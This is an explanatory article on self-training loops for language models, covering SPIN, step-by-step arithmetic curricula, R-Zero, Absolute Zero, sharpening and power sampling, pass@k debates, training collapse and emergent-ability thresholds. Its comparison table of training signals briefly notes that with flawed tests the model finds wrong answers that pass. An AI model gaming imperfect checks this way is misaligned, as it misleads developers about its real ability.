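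This process stops once the model gives each answer as often as people do. Suppose people answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the model gives each answer half the time. The human answer is A and the model's is B in 40% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 10%, so training favours A. Once the model also answers A 80% of the time, each kind of mismatch occurs in 16% of pairs, and their effects on training cancel out.

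In general, the best update is to change nothing when the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones. Each pair of answers is then equally likely to occur in either order. The combined loss on a pair and its reverse is −log(σ(x) × σ(−x)), where x measures how far the update shifts the balance between the two answers, and this loss is smallest at x = 0.

SPIN needs little ability from the base model because people have already written the winning answers. However, the model can't become better than those answers, and it learns their mistakes too. AlphaGo Zero was not limited in this way and surpassed a counterpart trained on human games within a day.

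## Moving to harder problems, including ones the model writes itself

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so the games stay challenging. A loop that trains on a fixed set of problems, however, runs out of material once the model solves everything within its reach. One remedy is to raise the difficulty in steps. The model trains at one level, writes answers to problems one level harder, trains on those answers and moves up again. Because nobody supplies answers above the first level, each step works only if the model, before any training at the new level, is already right often enough to learn from its own answers.

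### Adding longer and longer numbers

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) tested moving step by step to harder problems in arithmetic, where the number of digits gives an exact measure of difficulty. The main task was reverse addition, in which the units digit comes first, so the model can work out each carry as it writes. The model was a Transformer with 14 million parameters.

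1. It trains on 2 million correctly solved sums of 1 to 16 digits.
2. It answers 50,000 sums of 17 digits, always writing its most likely next digit.
3. It trains on all the data so far, with the newest answers making up half of what it sees.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with sums one digit longer.

This took the model to 100 digits with almost no errors, and nothing checked its answers along the way. The same procedure extended string copying from 10 characters to over 120.

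In theory, training a model on its own unselected output changes nothing on average, but moving step by step to harder problems differs in two ways. It uses the model's most likely answer instead of a random one, which is a form of sharpening. Also, the right answers all follow one rule, while many wrong ones are isolated slips. Lee and colleagues found that models memorised their particular mistakes but often still learned to solve longer sums.

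Harder tasks needed a filter.

| Task | Starting level | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | Collapsed within 10 rounds | Over 98% accurate up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | 13.7% on 6 by 6 digits after 7 rounds | Nearly perfect up to 9 by 9 |
| Shortest path in a maze | 9 moves | Collapsed | Reached 30 moves |

Neither filter uses known correct answers. Wrong answers to unfamiliar problems are usually too short, so the length filter drops any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. The other filter takes a vote among separately trained models, which make more varied mistakes than one model answering repeatedly. On 5-by-6-digit multiplication, single models were right 31% of the time on average, but when at least four of five models agreed, the shared answer was right 93.3% of the time. Voting discards many problems.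 If the five models erred independently, at least four would agree on the right answer to only about 3.5% of problems. This matters little when a program can easily write new ones.

On some tasks, models cannot progress to harder problems by training on their own answers. Models that learned multiplication without written intermediate steps did poorly on longer numbers, which Lee and colleagues say makes self-improvement infeasible.

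### When more self-made data makes things worse

Lee and colleagues also trained ten models on reverse addition of up to 10 digits and measured their accuracy on 11-digit sums before any training at that length. Each model then labelled between 10,000 and 1 million 11-digit sums and trained on them. For models that started below 98% accuracy, more self-labelled data lowered accuracy on both 11-digit and 12-digit sums. For those that started above 98%, the effect of more data was unclear.

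Every model trained on the same total number of 11-digit examples, because smaller sets were repeated more often. Larger sets contained more distinct mistakes. A model that is right 95% of the time writes about 500 wrong answers in the smallest set and 50,000 in the largest. It is easy to memorise 500 wrong answers as exceptions when each one is repeated many times.

The researchers used 98% as a cutoff to sort their models, so it doesn't locate a threshold precisely, and it applies to one task without a filter. It is still far higher than the success rate a loop with an answer key needs, which can be below 1%, because without a key every wrong answer goes into the training data.

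### How errors compound over ten steps

Suppose a model gets 1% of problems wrong at each new level because they are new, and each percentage point of wrong answers in its training data at one level adds 1.3 points to its error rate at the next. Its error rate is then 1% at the first level, 1 + 1.3 × 1 = 2.3% at the second and 1 + 1.3 × 2.3 = 4.0% at the third. If a filter discards four out of five wrong answers and keeps all the right ones, the error rate is about 1.3% at both the second and third levels.

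| Step | Wrong answers written, no filter | Wrong answers written, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 6.2% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 12.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 23.9% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 42.6% | 1.4% |

The figure of 1.3 new wrong labels for each existing one is invented, but the outcome depends on whether the figure is above or below one. If each wrong label caused half a new one on average, errors would settle at 2% without any filter. Above one, errors keep growing, as an infection does when each patient infects more than one other person. The filter cuts the effective figure from 1.3 to about 0.26, and it would still keep errors under control if the unfiltered figure were as high as roughly five.

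Experiments with planted errors fit this picture. Lee and colleagues added wrong answers to the reverse-addition data at round 5 or round 20 and let the loop run for five more rounds. Accuracy held up until the share of errors passed a threshold, which was higher at round 20, and then crashed. Errors that resembled the model's own, such as a dropped digit, hurt accuracy more than random numbers of the right length, probably because a network can learn a regular mistake as if it were part of the rule.

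### Letting the model write the questions

In most subjects, no program can generate a problem that is exactly one step harder than the last. Several recent methods have the model write the problems as well as solve them, and reward it for writing problems of the right difficulty.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of a base model, a challenger that writes maths questions and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each new question ten times. If p is the share of attempts that give the majority answer, the challenger's reward is

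1 − 2 × |p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the batch. Even splits earn 1, seven matching answers out of ten earn 0.6, and full agreement earns nothing. The updated challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and a program keeps those on which three to seven of ten answers match. The solver trains with GRPO on these, with the majority answer as the label, and the cycle starts again.

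The middle is a sensible target because GRPO has nothing to compare when a question always gets the same answer. Targeting accounts for part of the gain. The table gives average scores on seven maths tests, including those for a control with an untrained challenger.

| Base model | Before | Untrained challenger | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
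| Qwen3, 4 billion | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |

OctoThinker is a version of Llama with extra training. Questions from an untrained challenger gave about two thirds of the improvement for the larger Qwen3 model and a third for the smaller one.

Most of the gain came in the first round, and then it stopped.

| Qwen3 base model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
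|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The project page for *R-Zero* shows the same pattern for the 8-billion-parameter model, which gained 4.2 points in round one and 1.3 in the next two combined. Huang and colleagues observe that larger models start to decline later. The smallest model also gained the most in its first round, so these results show no sign of a minimum size for self-improvement to begin.

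### What happened to R-Zero's labels

The reward is flawed because agreement measures difficulty only if the question makes sense. An ambiguous or contradictory question also splits the solver's answers, so the challenger gets a high reward for it. Even for sound questions, the majority label is least reliable when the answers split evenly. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* reports that the share of correct labels, judged against a much stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

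Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, took 200 questions from each of five rounds and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge whether they were valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter on agreement to remove badly posed questions, since these tend to get scattered answers, but it lowered the valid share further. In round five, only 27.6% of the questions that passed the filter were valid, so nearly three quarters of the solver's training questions had no proper answer.

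To test whether invalid questions mattered, Li and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 1,273 questions, of which 507 were invalid, and trained another copy with those 507 repaired. The copy trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9, compared with 46.5 for the original set. Invalid questions therefore cause some of the decline, though probably not all of it. The questions also became repetitive. In round five, three types of problem made up 59.5% of the sample, and the penalty, which compares wording, had split the most common type into 22 clusters.

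Over ten rounds, R-Zero peaked at round three and finished 11.6 points below the untrained model. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) likewise reports a peak at round four of a 15-round run. Li and colleagues' version, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject invalid questions and uses a frozen copy of the base model to spot repeated problems. It scored highest after ten rounds, 5.8 points above the base model. However, GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the examples for the initial training, so R-Quest had outside help in learning to recognize invalid questions, an ability R-Zero lacked.

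### Running code to get the answers

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the labelling problem by having one model write small Python programs and solve tasks based on them. Running a program on an input gives the output. The model is then given two of these three items and has to work out the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself. Python checks its answer. Before accepting a task, the system confirms that the program runs, uses no forbidden packages and gives the same output when run twice. The only example at the start was a program that returns its input unchanged.

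In Absolute Zero, the model's reward for writing a task is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. With eight attempts, a task solved once would get 0.875, and one solved four times would get 0.5. This reward favours much harder problems than R-Zero's does. Absolute Zero can use such hard problems because the label is correct even when the solver rarely finds it.

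The scores below average the results on coding and maths tests.

| Base model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | +3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | +10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | +13.2 |

A model seems to benefit from already being good at the kind of task used in the loop. In maths, the 7-billion-parameter coding model started 3.6 points behind the general model of the same size and finished 0.7 points ahead.

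But correct labels don't guarantee a bigger gain. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero on the maths average for all four base models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. R-Zero practises maths questions directly, while Absolute Zero practises code and relies on the skill carrying over to maths. The comparison also used R-Zero's results from about its best round.

Writing questions also has a small competence threshold. In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote questions about images, and at first 30% of its responses contained no usable question and answer. Nearly all of its early progress was in getting the format right.

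### Using a self-written answer as a hint

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the model only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra", and the model writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. The first filter requires the model to reach the same answer again when it sees only the question, and again when it sees a paraphrase. The second drops questions that the model already answers consistently, leaving those of medium difficulty.

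Training then uses two versions of the model. The student gets only the question and attempts it. The teacher, a running average of the student's recent weights, also gets the self-written reasoning and answer. At every token of the student's attempt, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The self-written answer can thus influence the target without fully determining it, whereas in R-Zero the label is the target.

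Sick and colleagues tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. When it answered without reasoning first, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rose 10.2 points to 47.7%. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, it rose 4.0 points to 32.8%, a gain of about eight of the test's 198 questions. When they reran R-Zero, it gained 6.0 and 2.0 points on the same two tests. They used the number of rounds, filters and averaging that did best on MMLU, which slightly inflates the MMLU gain.

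The same untrained model scored 69.9% on MMLU when it could reason before answering, and the method raised that score by only 1.2 points. Much of the 10.2-point gain may therefore come from the model learning to give immediately the answers it could already reach by reasoning. Sick and colleagues write that the method "can only amplify existing knowledge".

Gains in one subject sometimes came with losses in another. The training data mixed topics from MMLU, GSM8K's word problems and HellaSwag (a test of everyday common sense). The effect was measured on 500 MATH problems.

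| Topics in the mixture | Change on MATH |
|---|---|
| MMLU and GSM8K | +7.6 |
| HellaSwag and GSM8K | −0.7 |
| All three | −4.9 |
| MMLU and HellaSwag | −8.5 |

Every mixture with HellaSwag topics lowered the score, even when it also contained word problems. A developer who tested only the subjects in the mixture would have missed the drop.

The method seems to resist wrong labels because the teacher ignores them. With the filters off and 75% of the answers replaced by wrong ones, the model finished 3.3 points above its starting score on MMLU, while a model trained to imitate the answers finished 4.4 points below. Training with no hints at all gained 3.1 points, which suggests that the wrong hints did no harm but added no information.

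### Does climbing make the loop self-amplifying?

A ladder of increasing difficulty mostly just keeps a training loop supplied with problems at the right level. The best evidence that a loop can also amplify itself comes from Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. They measured how many digits beyond its training length a model could handle with over 99% accuracy, and this margin grew roughly in step with the number of rounds. A wider margin lets the next round add several digits at once. If the margin were always a tenth of the length reached, going from 16 to 100 digits would take 20 rounds, compared with 84 at one digit per round. In practice, taking larger steps reduced the number of rounds needed to go from 5-by-5-digit to 10-by-10-digit multiplication from 41 to 19.

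It also depended on two conditions that are hard to meet elsewhere. First, the researchers used true accuracy to decide how much they could safely raise the difficulty each round, so they relied on correct answers for that, though not for the training labels. Second, a 100-digit sum needs the same rule as a 17-digit one, applied more often, whereas a harder maths problem may need an idea that the easier ones never used.

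The gains shrink when models write their own questions. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 5.5 points in R-Zero's first round, gained 0.4 and 0.6 in the next two, and lost 2.6 in the fourth. On-Policy Self-Training performed best at seven rounds and slightly worse at 12 and 20.

*RemoteZero* (2026) gives more direct evidence that progress slows because the supply of new problems runs out. On a fixed pool of problems about images of the Earth's surface, its loop went from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds and was levelling off. When the researchers instead doubled the accumulated data at each version, the model kept improving. Fresh problems removed the plateau, but continued improvement is a weaker result than improvement that speeds up.

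Absolute Zero is the most likely place to find amplification outside arithmetic, because its labels don't become less accurate as the problems get harder. Its stronger starting models tended to gain more, as they would in a self-amplifying loop. But the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models started with the same score and gained different amounts, so the starting score can't fully explain the gains.

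## How far a loop goes once it works

A steady supply of new problems keeps a loop running but doesn't determine how good the model can become. Training may only make the model more consistent at producing answers it could already produce occasionally, in which case the base model's ability limits how far the loop can go as well as whether it can start. Or training may produce skills that the base model lacked. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the checker brings in information from outside the model.

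### Sharpening saves computation

Sharpening can't add information to a model. Huang and colleagues trace this limit to the data-processing inequality. Any improvement has to come from good answers that the model already contains but rarely produces. Such answers can exist because a model can quickly compute the probability of any given solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find the most probable solution in every case.

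If a model's most probable solution to a problem has a probability of 1%, the model needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of writing it at least once. Fine-tuning on the most probable attempt in each batch lets the model do this search once, during training. After the solution's probability passes 50%, the model can find it in a single attempt by always writing the most likely next token. This is because a solution's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if it is above 50%, each token's probability is too, and no other token can be more likely at that point.

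Sharpening takes more attempts when the model starts out weak. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to the average of 1 ÷ (probability of the most probable solution), which Fu and colleagues later called the policy condition number. Halving the share of problems on which sharpening fails takes about four times as many attempts.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that several methods aim at the same *power distribution*, which is formed by raising the base model's probability for each complete solution to a power α greater than one, then rescaling so that the total is 100%. A special sampler can draw from this distribution, at least approximately, without any training. Reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own log-probability, with a penalty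 of strength β for drifting from the base model, has this distribution as its exact optimum, with α = 1 + 1/β. Fine-tuning on the sampler's solutions also approximates it.

They tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model, using α = 4 and samples for 500 training problems, without the true answers. They tested it on 500 other problems from MATH.

| Model | How it answers | Accuracy |
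|---|---|---|
| Base model | Ordinary sampling | 50.8% |
| Base model | Low temperature | 68.3% |
| Base model | Power sampling | 71.4% |
| After fine-tuning | Ordinary sampling | 64.3% |
| After fine-tuning | Low temperature | 72.2% |

Fine-tuning added 13.5 points under ordinary sampling, but lowering the base model's temperature added 17.5. At low temperature, the fine-tuned model scored only 3.9 points higher than the base model. Much of the gain from sharpening was therefore available without training.

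Low temperature differs from power sampling because it applies the power to each token separately rather than to the whole solution. Suppose two opening steps are equally likely, and one leads to a single certain continuation while the other leads to ten equally likely ones. Low temperature leaves the two openings equally likely. With α = 4, power sampling makes the opening with the single continuation 1,000 times as likely as the other, because each complete solution from the other opening is ten times less likely.

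Whether any of this raises accuracy depends on one condition. Tomihari and Sato prove that, as α increases, accuracy on a problem changes at a rate equal to the covariance between being correct and having a high log-probability. For right-or-wrong answers this is

a × (1 − a) × (average log-probability of correct attempts − average log-probability of wrong ones),

where a is the current accuracy. Sharpening helps only while correct solutions are, on average, the more probable ones. Suppose a model has twelve correct solutions with a probability of 5% each and one wrong solution with 40%. It is right 60% of the time, and a vote over final answers would usually be right. Power sampling would lower its accuracy to 16% with α = 2 and 0.3% with α = 4, because no single correct solution is as likely as the wrong one.

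Tomihari and Sato included a control model with random weights. Power sampling raised the probability of that model's solutions, but its accuracy stayed at zero. They acknowledge that gains can be small when the base model is weak, and they tested no model above about 7 billion parameters.

### Does reinforcement learning exceed the base model?

The information argument doesn't cover a loop with an answer key, because each verdict can give the model information it didn't already contain. A verdict carries 0.72 bits on average if the model is right 20% of the time, but only 0.011 bits if it is right 0.1% of the time. A loop with reliable rewards can therefore teach the model something new in principle, though most slowly where the model is weakest. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, starting from random play. Researchers disagree about whether language models do so in practice.

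Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning doesn't extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model. They measure capacity with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems on 2% of attempts. If training raises that rate to 60% on six of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other four, pass@1 rises from 2% to 36%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 60%.

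Real models showed a milder version of this pattern. Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, including models from Zeng and colleagues' runs. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt in mathematics, programming and tasks with images. With tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

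Lucky guesses could produce a similar crossover. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time, and a model with more varied answers is more likely to hit it by chance. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the 25 hardest school word problems that each model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 from the base model and 23 from the trained model. The crossover also appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although they read only a small sample of solutions.

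Reinforcement learning is still useful despite this finding, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts doesn't help anyone who lacks a checker to pick out the right attempt. Even if the base model sets a ceiling, these runs left most of the possible gain unrealized. After training with six different algorithms, pass@1 was still 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256.

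Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reproduced the negative result. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning changed pass@256 by −0.5 points on average. Their own method, which runs for three rounds, raised it 9.8 points above the base models. Each round begins with up to 256 attempts per problem to find the problems the model can barely solve or can't solve. The model then trains on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that boundary, followed by reinforcement learning on a suitable range of difficulty. The method adds outside solutions and also changes the choice of problems, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Yue and colleagues' result suggests that the solutions mattered, since a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions clearly beat its base model along the whole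 pass@k curve.

### Evidence for new skills

Other researchers report that reinforcement learning alone can go further. Tomihari and Sato cite ProRL (Liu et al., 2025), which found that prolonged training can produce a model that beats the base model even on broad pass@k tests. Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three problems than models trained on the original problems.

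*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to combining skills in this way. Its problems chained several small calculations, each using the previous result. One model had seen two-part chains during fine-tuning, and another had practised only the separate calculations. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts improved the first model but not the second, although the second had every individual skill. The paper describes this finding as in tension with Lifan Yuan and colleagues' result.

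The results might disagree because some base models already try the right combination more often than others. Suppose a model gets each of three calculations right 80% of the time and chains them properly in one attempt in 100. It succeeds in about 0.5% of attempts, and roughly 8% of its groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If it chains them only once in a million attempts, a run of 100,000 attempts will almost certainly contain no success. Both models would look unable to do the task in an ordinary test, but only the first would produce successes for the loop to reinforce. Nobody has measured these rates in both sets of experiments, so this explanation is a guess.

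The choice of k also affects what counts as new. If a model solves a kind of problem once in 20,000 attempts, its pass@256 is only 1.3%, and a researcher would probably call the problem out of reach. But 5.3 million attempts at such problems, the number of attempts in DeepSeek's run, would produce about 265 successes. Training could then turn a task that looked impossible into an easy one by amplifying something the base model did very rarely. Yue and colleagues studied shorter runs on standard problem sets and left open whether larger-scale training could overtake the base model.

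### Why reliable rewards can still reduce variety

Yue and colleagues also tracked one run over time. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. Elsewhere they found that training raised success rates on many problems to nearly 100% but increased the number of problems with no successes.

One possible explanation is that the model makes too few attempts at each problem. With eight attempts per problem, a solution that works 1% of the time is missing from 92% of groups. The model learns nothing about a problem from a group with no successes, while training on other problems keeps reinforcing whatever style works for them. This can make the rare solution even less likely, because the same weights produce both. Raising the number of attempts from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

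Part of the loss occurs because the trained model's output is less random than the base model's. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until the two were equally random, its pass@k improved but stayed below the base model's. GRPO may also contribute. Tomihari and Sato cite a finding by Andre He and colleagues that it tends to reinforce already probable solutions and neglect rare correct ones.

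Song and colleagues, by contrast, found that the variety of correct solutions did not decline when their loop used true answers. This may be because their loop ran for only a few rounds on easier problems, or because of other differences in method. A reliable checker therefore removes one cause of declining variety, but variety may still decline for other reasons.

### Losing ground during training

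A model can also lose the skill that the loop is training. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to write competition programs, using a program that marked each attempt right or wrong. Lin used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, and did not score attempts against the rest of their group. In a 200-step run with the larger model, using one random seed, accuracy rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps and fell to nearly zero by the end. When Lin restarted training from the step-50 model, accuracy was 81% after 20 more steps, but a restart from step 150 ended at zero.

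The main experiments chained ten stretches of 20 steps.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy after ten stretches | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5 |
| REINFORCE, stopping each stretch near its expected peak | 22.2% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 5 |
| GRPO with the same early stopping | 17.0% | 3 |

Within a stretch, accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 17.6 points under REINFORCE and 16.5 points under GRPO. GRPO's advantage came from carrying more of its gains into the next stretch. Adding early stopping didn't make GRPO safe, since one of the three runs that combined them fell to zero in its final stretch. Under REINFORCE, about 78% of each drop typically happened in a single step, which leaves little warning. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent the collapses. Lin suggests that the penalty tied each new stretch to the damaged model left by the previous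 one.

On one test of Python problems, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.0%, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 37.7%, and models trained with REINFORCE for five stretches averaged 12.3%. On a second Python test, the five-stretch models averaged 41.5%, while the untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 34.2%. The instability within runs is well documented, but results on the two tests conflict about whether the trained models ended up worse.

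Lin attributes the declines to training that narrows the model around habits that earned rewards early on. Lin also notes that the model wasn't forgetting one task while learning another, because the problems didn't change. C++ programs tested skills outside the training, but the main comparison lacks an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, so it can't show a loss of those skills.

According to Lin's summary, Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that repeated rounds of fine-tuning or preference training raised pass@1 but reduced the variety of outputs and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem, an effect they named *self-improvement reversal*. The models also improved mostly on easier problems. A developer who tracked only an average score would see only progress. Sick and colleagues' loop likewise improved general-knowledge scores, but some mixtures of topics lowered mathematics scores.

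### Training without any selection

The best-known warning about training on unselected output is a 2023 paper by Shumailov and colleagues, subtitled *Training on Generated Data Makes Models Forget*. This forgetting can arise by chance alone. Suppose each model exactly reproduces the answer frequencies in 100 samples from the previous one, and the first model answers A 70% of the time and B 30%. The average share of A across many such chains stays at 70%. But once a batch happens to contain no B, no later model in that chain can produce it. About 70% of the chains end up always answering A, and the rest always answering B. The chance that two answers from the same model differ shrinks by an average of 1% per generation, so it halves in about 69 generations.

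GPT-2 collapsed much faster in *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models*, where one version was repeating itself after 133 updates. Its error on its own text had fallen almost to zero while its error on human text rose. Higher learning rates sped up the collapse, as did larger model size across a range of about 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

Chance wasn't the only cause, though. The model sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which raises each token's probability to the power 1.25 before rescaling. If training reproduced those samples exactly, a choice between two tokens at 60% and 40% would reach 98% and 2% after ten rounds. The sampling settings favoured likely text in every round, even though the experiment had no checker. Each update also used a single short passage, which adds a lot of noise.

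Keeping human data in the mixture limits the damage. In a simple estimation problem, each generation estimates an average from samples and produces a new batch of samples from its estimate. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of random error, and after ten generations the variance of the error is ten times its starting value. If each generation instead uses all the batches so far, including the original real one, generation i adds only 1/i of the new batch's error to the estimate. The variance is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times its starting value, which is 1.55 times after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65 times. This result covers only random error, and real data wouldn't stop a systematic bias in the generated text from accumulating as that text came to dominate the mixture.

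Checking the generated data works against systematic errors. Suppose that copying turns 5% of correct answers into wrong ones in each generation. Without a checker, a model that starts at 80% falls to 48% after ten generations. With one, filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by r, the checker's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. Accuracy then settles where the gain from filtering equals the loss from copying, at

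(0.95 × r − 1) ÷ (r − 1),

or at zero if this is negative.

| r | Accuracy settles at |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 1.33 | 80% |
| 1.2 | 70% |
| 1.1 | 45% |
| 1.05 | 0% |

A weak checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has an r of 1.33, so it can hold accuracy at 80% indefinitely. A positive Youden's index is no longer enough, because the gains from filtering must also outweigh the losses from copying.

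### How long the gains last

The same calculation suggests why independent checkers support longer runs. A checker that doesn't depend on the model can keep the same r as the model improves. When a model grades itself, r drifts towards 1 as training removes the mistakes the model can recognise, which would explain why the gains in Song and colleagues' loop faded quickly. As r falls, the level at which accuracy settles also falls, so accuracy could rise, level off and then decline if the loop continues. Training by majority vote followed this pattern, as did R-Zero after about three rounds.

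| Source of signal | New information | What usually ends the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Game rules with search | Yes | Search stops finding better moves than the network |
| Answer key or proof assistant | Yes | Remaining problems produce no successes, or training becomes unstable |
| Tests with errors | Yes | The model finds wrong answers that pass |
| The model's own grading | No | The model accepts its remaining mistakes |
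| Majority vote | No | The model settles on its initial favourites, right or wrong |

Training can collapse even when an independent checker keeps the verdicts reliable, as it did in Lin's loop. Language models with answer keys also lack a search like AlphaGo Zero's. When they run out of successes to train on, the outside help in Cai and colleagues' experiments is one of the few methods shown to expand what they can solve.

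When the training signal comes only from the model itself, a developer can estimate the gain before training with little compute. Tomihari and Sato's base model scored 50.8% with ordinary sampling and 68.0% when they kept the attempt with the highest average log-probability out of four. After fine-tuning, single attempts scored 64.3%, close to that estimate. The gain is harder to forecast for a loop with an answer key. The base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts, measures which problems are within reach at the start, but one success on a hard problem can make others solvable later.

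## How sharp the threshold is, and whether small models predict larger ones

Most experiments on self-training loops use models with fewer than about 70 billion parameters, and many use models with one to eight billion. What they imply for larger models depends partly on how sharp a competence threshold is. "Sharp" can mean that the direction of training reverses at an exact value, as it does where a checker's Youden's index passes zero, or that the ability behind that value appears suddenly as models grow. The reversal can be exact even if the ability improves gradually.

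### A smooth ability that crosses zero

Imagine a family of models that grade their own answers. Every model starts at 30% accuracy and accepts 60% of its wrong answers. Youden's index, J, rises by 0.05 each time the model doubles in size. If training reproduces the accepted answers exactly and the acceptance rates stay fixed, the Bayes calculation gives:

| Parameters | J | Accuracy after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
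|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −0.10 | 26.3% | 6.5% | under 0.1% |
| 2 billion | −0.05 | 28.2% | 15.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 billion | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 31.7% | 48.8% | 95.9% |
| 16 billion | 0.10 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 99.9% |

Judging ability grows by the same small step from each row to the next. The 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter models are 3.5 points apart after one round and 95 points apart after 50. The repeated rounds create the jump, and someone who saw only the last column could easily conclude that a new ability had appeared at around 4 billion parameters.

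In real loops, acceptance rates drift as the model changes, so the outcome is less clear-cut than this. It is also hard to tell in advance whether a model's J is above or below zero, because distinguishing a J of 0.05 from zero takes roughly 750 correct and 750 wrong attempts. The Knights and Knaves study had 50 of each.

Take-off in reinforcement learning also has an abrupt outcome and a gradual cause. In the puzzle world, nearly every run learned the new behaviour everywhere or not at all, but the chance of learning it rose gradually with the number of successful groups. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues warn that luck decides the outcome near the threshold, so a single run can mislead in either direction. If each run has an even chance of success, three runs in a row will all fail one time in eight.

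### Do all-or-nothing scores create the jumps?

*Emergent abilities* are abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that researchers could not have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) made the term well known. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

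If a model writes a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole number is right with probability p⁵.

| Each digit right | Average wrong digits | Whole number right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.1% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 16.8% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59.0% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the score for complete answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the jump. A model with 0.2% accuracy has a 61% chance of getting nothing right on 200 questions, so it can appear unable to do the task.

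Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, the jump disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of complete answers. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on complete answers. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, were measured with one of two all-or-nothing scores.

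This matters for self-training because the reward is often all-or-nothing too. A checker that compares final answers gives no reward for getting four digits out of five correct. The jump may misrepresent how the model's ability grows, but it does change how much signal the training loop receives.

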